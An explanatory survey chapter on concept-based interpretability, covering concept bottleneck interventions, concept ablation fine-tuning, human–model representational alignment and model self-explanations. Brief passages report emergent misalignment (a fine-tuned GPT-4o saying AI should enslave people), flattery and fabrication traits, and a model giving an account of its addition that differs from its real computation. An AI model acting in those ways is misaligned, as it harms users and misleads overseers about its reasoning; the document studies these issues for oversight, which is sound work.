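Corrections to the bird model look more effective with the oracle than they would be in use. All birds of a species have the same stored labels, so each correction is based on what the species usually looks like, and enough corrections nearly identify the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their bird results optimistic, although they did skip attributes that were out of sight. Collins and colleagues later found markedly higher accuracy when the corrections came from labels for the species than when they came from people's labels for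 individual photographs. This problem affects the knee results less, because each X-ray had its own labels, mostly from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but say that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

Unlike an oracle, a real supervisor also has to decide which predicted values to doubt. People in the HIVE study found many explanations of wrong predictions convincing, so a supervisor could easily accept a wrong value that looks plausible. Checking also takes time, and people miss many of the concepts on a long list. If she changes values that were already right, the model may end up worse than it was without her.

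People do not always know when to intervene, and they are not always right when they do. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this by training models to predict when a person is more likely than the model to be right about a concept, and to defer to the person only then. The supervisor no longer has to search for mistakes. But this training requires a record of that person's past answers, and the person's reliability may change with practice or tiredness.

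Real people have also corrected models by removing concepts. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Mert Yuksekgonul, Maggie Wang and James Zou trained classifiers on photographs in which an irrelevant thing often appeared beside the object, such as a dog beside a table. Participants saw the concepts that counted towards a class and removed those they thought should not count. This significantly improved accuracy on photographs without the irrelevant thing, even though the researchers didn't retrain the models or use any of the new photographs.

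These participants changed a weight rather than a concept value, so a single decision affected every photograph. The decision was also easier, because anyone can see that a dog is irrelevant to whether something is a table, whereas judging a bird's beak in poor light takes skill. A supervisor with little time may do better to correct what a model relies on in general than to correct its answers one by one. But the edit works only if the misleading concept is on the list and its value represents that concept and little else.

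### Concept layers in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same design to text. For example, a restaurant review classifier could first score each review for concepts such as "slow service" and "overpriced", then use these scores to compute whether the review is positive. A manager who thinks complaints about price should not count could switch off the "overpriced" concept.

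An earlier method, *text bottleneck models*, had GPT-4 label the concepts in every text. That becomes expensive with large collections, and each new text needs another call to GPT-4. The 2024 system does not need a language model to label its texts and can learn from collections of more than 500,000 texts. Its reported accuracy is close to that of ordinary classifiers, and sometimes better.

Writing text is harder than classifying it, because no practical list of concepts could contain everything a model needs to choose the next word. The system therefore adds a second set of numbers, which have no names. This creates the separate route that Koh and colleagues warned about, because a supervisor could turn down "toxic" in the named part while the unnamed part still carried it. To prevent this, the developers train the unnamed part so that the named concepts are hard to detect in it. Information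 about those concepts can still remain there in a form that the detector used in training misses.

### Removing a concept during training

Developers can also supervise a language model's concepts without adding a layer for them. They usually adapt an existing model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and the model may learn more from these than they intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave people. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

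The standard remedy is better training data, but a developer may not have any that shows where the lesson shouldn't apply. In 2025, Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning* as an alternative. They first look for directions in the model's activations that might carry the unwanted lesson, using sparse autoencoders or a standard statistical method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. They read the texts whose activations line up most strongly with each direction to decide which directions represent something unwanted. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions from the activations.

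If a is a list of activations and d is an unwanted direction of length 1, the activations after removal are

a′ = a − (a · d) d.

If a = (3, 1) holds two activations and the unwanted direction is d = (0.8, 0.6), then a · d = 3. Subtracting 3d from a gives a′ = (3 − 2.4, 1 − 1.8) = (0.6, −0.8). The product a′ · d is 0, so nothing remains along the unwanted direction.

Training strengthens whatever helps the model match its examples. If the developers remove the direction for a concept such as "harmful advice" at every training step, strengthening that direction cannot help, so the model has to learn the examples in some other way. After fine-tuning, the developers stop removing the direction and run the model normally.

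Casademunt and colleagues tried this on the insecure code and on two multiple-choice tasks whose training examples contained misleading cues. On the code task, the method reduced harmful answers to general questions by a factor of about ten. The models did no worse at the task they were trained on, which was writing insecure code. This is a good test of whether the method can keep one learned behavior without the other, although a developer would normally want to keep a more useful behavior.

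The method depends on someone recognising the unwanted direction, and a name based on the strongest examples may be too narrow or wrong. A model may also represent the same thing in other ways, much as a concept can leak through a bottleneck. This could be one reason some harmful answers remained.

Another method from the same year does nearly the opposite. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions for traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. While fine-tuning a model on data that would normally strengthen a trait, they added the trait's direction to the activations. The added direction helped the model match the data, so training did less to strengthen the trait in the model itself. When they stopped adding the direction, the trait was weaker than it would otherwise have been. Subtracting the direction after training also suppressed the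 trait, but it lowered the model's scores on a general knowledge test more than adding the direction during training did.

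## Models whose concepts differ from people's

A supervisor who changes the value of "black cap" assumes that the model's version of the concept covers roughly the same birds as hers. The argument for explaining models in concepts depends on the same assumption. But two things that seem similar to a person may produce very different activations in a network. Researchers can measure how often people and models agree by giving both the same task.

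### Which of three objects is different?

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the others, without being told which features to compare. If the pictures show a lizard, a leaf and a dog, she will probably pick the leaf, because the other two are animals. Someone who compared colours would pick the dog. She might well put the lizard and the leaf together if the third picture showed a fire engine instead of the dog. Two objects therefore count as similar if people keep them together whatever the third object is.

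Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million answers about pictures of 1,854 objects. That many objects can form about a billion sets of three, so the answers cover fewer than one set in 200. To fill in the rest, a program gives each object a weight on each of several *dimensions* and adjusts the weights until they predict the answers people gave. The similarity of objects i and j is

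S_ij = Σ w_im w_jm,

where w_im is the weight of object i on dimension m. When the third object is k, the predicted probability that a person keeps i and j together is

e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk)).

The table shows invented weights for a person and a network that use the same two dimensions differently.

| Object | Person: animal | Person: green | Network: animal | Network: green |
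|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leaf | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the person, the lizard and the dog have a similarity of 4, the lizard and the leaf 1, and the dog and the leaf 0. She picks the leaf as the odd one out with a probability of e^4 / (e^4 + e^1 + e^0), or about 0.94. For the network, the lizard and the dog have a similarity of 1, and the lizard and the leaf 4, so it picks the dog with the same probability.

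The program starts with 150 dimensions and random weights. It keeps most weights at or near zero, allows no negative weights, and drops dimensions that matter for very few objects. People name the dimensions only after the program has found them, by looking at the objects with the largest weights on each, much as analysts name the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Mahner and colleagues generated odd-one-out answers for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each set of three pictures, they compared the model's activations in the layer before the output and chose the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. Fitting 20 million of these answers produced 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

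Two experts then judged whether each dimension was mainly *semantic*, such as being food, or mainly visual, such as being round or green. They did not know which dimensions came from people. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while visual and mixed ones were much more common for the network. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions.

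The similarities for people and for VGG-16 correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. Even these pairs could differ in important ways. One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but some animals had very low weights on it while cages and mesh had high ones. The network may have learned to associate animals with the bars in front of them, but the comparison cannot establish the cause.

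An analyst who looked only at the network could easily have missed this. Mahner and colleagues used heatmaps to find the parts of a picture that affected each dimension, and generated new pictures that scored highly on it. Both methods seemed to confirm the names people had given the dimensions. The mismatch became clear only when the researchers looked for pictures that had a high weight on a dimension for people and a low one for the network, or the reverse. An analyst checking the name "animal" should therefore look for animals that don't activate the model concept, and for other things that do.

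People and the network also often gave the same answer for different reasons. This agreement helps a person predict the network's answers to ordinary questions, but she may be badly wrong about its answer to an unusual one, such as a picture of an empty cage.

The task may exaggerate the difference between people and networks. People who have time to compare three objects can think about what the objects are for, but recognising a single object may depend much more on its appearance. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that human object recognition could also have a visual bias.

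Networks newer and larger than VGG-16 do not automatically agree better with people. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a network's size and design made almost no difference to this agreement, while its training data and the task it learned mattered much more. The networks represented people's concepts of food and animals well, but not their concepts of royal or sports-related objects.

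*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compares 162 models and finds that many dimensions of their representations recur across models. People found these shared dimensions easier to interpret than those specific to a single model. The shared dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices more accurately (42% against 37%, where guessing gives 33%). Looking for concepts that recur across models may therefore help find ones that people can understand. But 42% is still not much better than guessing. Someone supervising a particular model also has to consider the dimensions that no other model shares.

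### Retraining a model towards human judgements

If a model groups things differently from people, developers can try to change the model. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this with several widely used vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. The main obstacle was that retraining a large model takes far more human answers than people can reasonably supply.

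The researchers therefore built a *teacher* model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices. They took an existing network and adjusted its activations with a linear formula, x′ = Wx + b, to predict those choices. The teacher matched 61.7% of the choices in a test. The best possible score was about 66.7%, because people disagree with each other.

The teacher then answered questions about ImageNet photographs. The researchers first grouped the photographs by the teacher's activations, then made sets of three with two photographs from one group and one from another. For each set, the teacher gave a probability for every possible answer, which gives more information than the answer alone. The researchers then trained the other models to reproduce these probabilities and penalized the models for moving too far from their original weights.

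To test the result, the researchers asked 473 people new odd-one-out questions of three kinds. *Coarse* questions compared very different things, *fine* questions compared things within one category, and *boundary* questions tested where a category ends. The table shows how often the models gave the answer that most people gave. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

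| Type of question | Models before | Models after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The models were already good at boundaries between categories, which image classifiers learn from their labels, but much worse at broad groupings. One classifier matched people on only 36.1% of the coarse questions, barely better than guessing. In that model, the activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits, probably because the images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After retraining, the lizard activations were closer to those for other animals.

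The retrained models seem to beat people on the coarse questions, which can happen when answers are scored against the majority choice. If seven people in ten choose the leaf, a model that always chooses the leaf matches the majority every time, while an individual matches it only seven times in ten.

Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. People take longer over difficult choices, so the researchers compared response times with how evenly a model's probabilities were spread. For coarse questions, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterward.

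The models also got better at other tasks. When they learned new classes from one labelled photograph per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. All the models improved on photographs of subgroups they had not trained on, such as new kinds of animal within a familiar class. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them.

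These results are good evidence that human groupings are useful to a model. They do not show that the retrained models are easier for people to understand, because neither similarity judgements nor accuracy measures whether someone can predict a model's answers. A model could also learn to group lizards with dogs by using a feature nobody would think of. Mahner and colleagues' comparison suggests this is a real possibility, since the same choices often came from different dimensions.

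Muttenthaler and colleagues also doubt that perfect agreement with people is always desirable, because human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions and may vary between cultures. Also, if a mole classifier uses a real sign of cancer that dermatologists do not know about, retraining it to match their judgements might make it stop using that sign.

### Categories in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their categories might be closer to people's. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 language models with the results of classic psychology experiments. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include Eleanor Rosch's ratings of how typical each item is.

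A language model converts a word into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers used a program to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then compared the clusters with those categories on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Average agreement was about 0.45 for the embeddings at the models' input and about 0.55 for those in each model's best-matching layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times larger.

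Agreement within categories was much weaker. For each item, the researchers measured how similar its embedding was to that of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird". If the models represented typicality as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. BERT's rankings had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, but most of the newer models that generate text scored below 0.15.

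A list of concepts from such a model could therefore name the right categories but mislead people about their members. If an explanation cites "bird", a person will probably think of something like a robin, but has little reason to expect the model's concept to respond more strongly to robins than to penguins.

However, the direction of a single word's embedding is a crude measure of typicality, because a model may do much more processing before it answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) instead asked 105 language models to name one member of each of several categories. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's first answers. For fruits, 14% of people named oranges first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were oranges.

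The models favour typical members when they produce text, and far more uniformly than people do. The comparison is loose, because the human answers come from earlier studies and some questions were worded differently. It also measures only which example is given first, and a person who says "oak" may think a maple is just as good an example of a tree. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from the embeddings alone that language models lack typical members.

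Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tried to get a better measure with sparse autoencoders. They represented each word by the set of learned features it activated. The similarity of two words was the number of features they shared, divided by the number that either one activated. If these features correspond to meaningful properties, "robin" should share more of them with "bird" than "penguin" does.

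The features matched human typicality no better than the original activations did. Within most categories, the correlation was close to zero. The features were also no better at recovering the categories themselves. The main results come from a very small language model, with 270 million parameters, but tests of other models gave similar results.

In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to each noun and found that many of the noun's original features switched off. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should keep the features that "shovel" activates and add some for the colour. This problem matters more for explanations, because someone who reads a list of active features as a list of properties could conclude that the model no longer represents the object as a shovel, when only the description of its colour has changed.

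Models and people also differ in which events they consider typical. *Hey, guess what* (2026) measures how well their judgements of typical and atypical events agree, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both kinds of event (0.43 and 0.51). Expectations about events are not the same as typicality within a category, but they affect how people interpret an explanation that mentions an event.

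### Whether models compress more than people

Shani and colleagues explain the difference by a trade-off between compression and meaning. Putting robins and penguins together under "bird" saves space but loses the differences between them. To measure the trade-off, they score a grouping by

L = complexity + β × distortion,

where a lower score is better and β sets how much distortion matters. *Complexity* is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. With N items in groups of sizes n_1, n_2 and so on, it equals

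log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c.

If all the items are in one group, complexity is 0 because knowing an item's group gives no information about which item it is. If each of eight items has its own group, complexity is 3 bits. *Distortion* is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, so it is low when the members of each group are close together.

With β set to 1, the language models' clusters consistently scored lower than human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning and allow more flexible reasoning.

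The comparison favours the models, though, because it measures all distances between the models' own embeddings. For example, a model might place four words along a line, with "robin" at 0, "sparrow" at 1, "penguin" at 5 and "seal" at 6. People would group the three birds together, but a clustering program would group the penguin with the seal, which is closer to it than the other birds are.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Score |
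|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / seal | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, seal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The second grouping scores much better, even though it is slightly more complex. But k-means, the program that formed the models' clusters, works by reducing this kind of distortion. For a given number of groups, no grouping can have less distortion than the best one k-means could find. So human categories would probably score worse than k-means clusters on almost any set of embeddings, whether or not people compress less than models.

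A fairer test would also score both groupings using distances derived from human similarity judgements, such as the odd-one-out answers. By those distances, a penguin might well be closer to a robin than to a seal, and the human categories could score better.

The compression scores also had no clear relationship with how well the models did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The finding that embeddings reflect human categories better than they reflect typicality does not depend on these scores, and it is more useful to someone trying to interpret a model.

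### Teaching a model's concept to people

When a model has a concept that people lack, people can try to learn the concept instead of retraining the model. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tested this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Because it did not learn from human games, it might have found ideas that chess players had missed.

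AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers looked for positions where it strongly preferred one continuation to another, and compared its activations along the two. They then searched for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the list of activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the list along the rejected one. Many vectors can meet this condition, so they favoured those with few nonzero entries. Unlike a concept activation vector, v does not require anyone to label examples of a concept first.

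Most vectors found this way would be useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two further tests.

- **Whether the concept is new.** They collected activations from AlphaZero's own games and from games between people, and kept a vector only if combinations of the first set could reproduce it more accurately than combinations of the second.
- **Whether it can be taught.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. After training it on some of these positions, they checked whether it did better on others.

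Four leading grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on the selected concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the score also measured how well the players could predict the program. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

This result is encouraging because the players had to apply what they had learned to new positions and received no verbal explanation. But four players is a very small sample. If the solutions had taught them nothing, and each player was equally likely to score higher or lower the second time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved.

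The study also had no control group. The players might have improved because they had warmed up, because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for surprising moves in general. To rule out these explanations, the researchers could have shown other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, then given them the same final puzzles. The original players would have to do better than that group to show that they had learned the particular concepts.

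Chess is also an unusually good subject for this kind of teaching. AlphaZero's strength gives players a reason to trust its unfamiliar ideas, and they can test an idea by playing it. A dermatologist who studied a mole classifier in the same way might learn a new sign of melanoma, or she might learn to recognise the rulers that doctors put beside suspicious moles. Either would make her better at predicting the classifier, so she could not tell from her score which she had learned.

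Teaching is safer when it uses only concepts that experts already accept. In *HuTCH*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues do this for volunteers learning to tell bees from wasps. An entomologist chose body hair as the sign of a bee and a narrow waist as the sign of a wasp, and marked examples of each. The system computes a concept activation vector for each sign and highlights the parts of a new photograph that best match it.

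On 120 test photographs, the highlighted regions matched the expert's markings better than a saliency map did. The average overlap was 0.275 for the highlighted regions and 0.155 for the saliency map, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers did not test whether the highlights helped anyone learn.

Even if the system's highlights help people, they will teach them about bees rather than about the network. The system gets the network's answer, then looks for hair if the answer is "bee" and for a narrow waist if it is "wasp". It would highlight hair on a bee even if the network had recognised the insect by the flower it was sitting on.

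### Giving a model's concept a name

The grandmasters had no words for the concepts they learned from AlphaZero, which makes those concepts hard to discuss or teach to other players. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models need new words, or *neologisms*, for concepts that only one of them has. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative, much like Rosch's basic-level categories.

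They also propose a way to teach such a word to a language model. Developers add the word to the model's vocabulary with a new embedding, then train only that embedding on examples of the concept. For example, they could pair requests for a "blick" answer with long answers until the word reliably produces long ones. The rest of the model stays the same, so the word affects only requests that contain it.

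In their first tests, Hewitt and colleagues created one word that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made them more varied. Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues extended the method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They created words for flattery, incorrect answers and several concepts more complex than these, and taught a model more than one new word at a time.

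They also asked the model what the new words meant. To check a definition, they replaced the new word with it in a request and measured whether the effect was the same. This is a sensible test because a definition can sound plausible without describing what the word does. They found that some definitions contained *machine-only synonyms*, their term for words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but affect the model in much the same way.

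Machine-only synonyms show that a person and a model can use the same word differently. The model may respond to the word exactly as intended, even though the definition that works for the model means something else to the person. Testing a definition on the model shows whether the model can use it, but not whether a person can. Testing that would require giving a person the definition and asking her to predict the model's answers.

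Most of these experiments also taught models concepts that people already had, such as length and flattery. They are stronger evidence that people can teach models new words than that people can learn new concepts from models. People who read decision sets with unfamiliar names found that learning a word takes effort too.

### Which concepts a model can put into words

People need to search a language model's activations because the model cannot be relied on to describe all its own concepts accurately. Its explanation of an answer may be fluent but have little to do with the calculation behind it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method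 of adding the units and carrying the 1.

That description gives a correct way to add the numbers, which the model presumably learned from text written by people. But a user who trusted it would be wrong about how the model adds. She might expect the model to make the mistakes schoolchildren make, such as forgetting to carry, but a poor estimate of the sum could cause quite different ones.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues asked more broadly which internal representations a language model can put into words. Those representations are the most convenient for a supervisor, because she can ask the model about them without training a classifier or collecting examples. But if she relies on asking, she will miss any representation that affects the output and that the model cannot report, as seems to have happened with the two parts of the addition. She may not notice the gap, since the model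 can still answer fluently.

A representation that a model can report may still differ from the concept its name suggests. If a model uses the word "animal" for something that also covers cages, asking it whether it relied on animals will not reveal the difference. A user would have to show it an empty cage and see whether it responds as if an animal were there.
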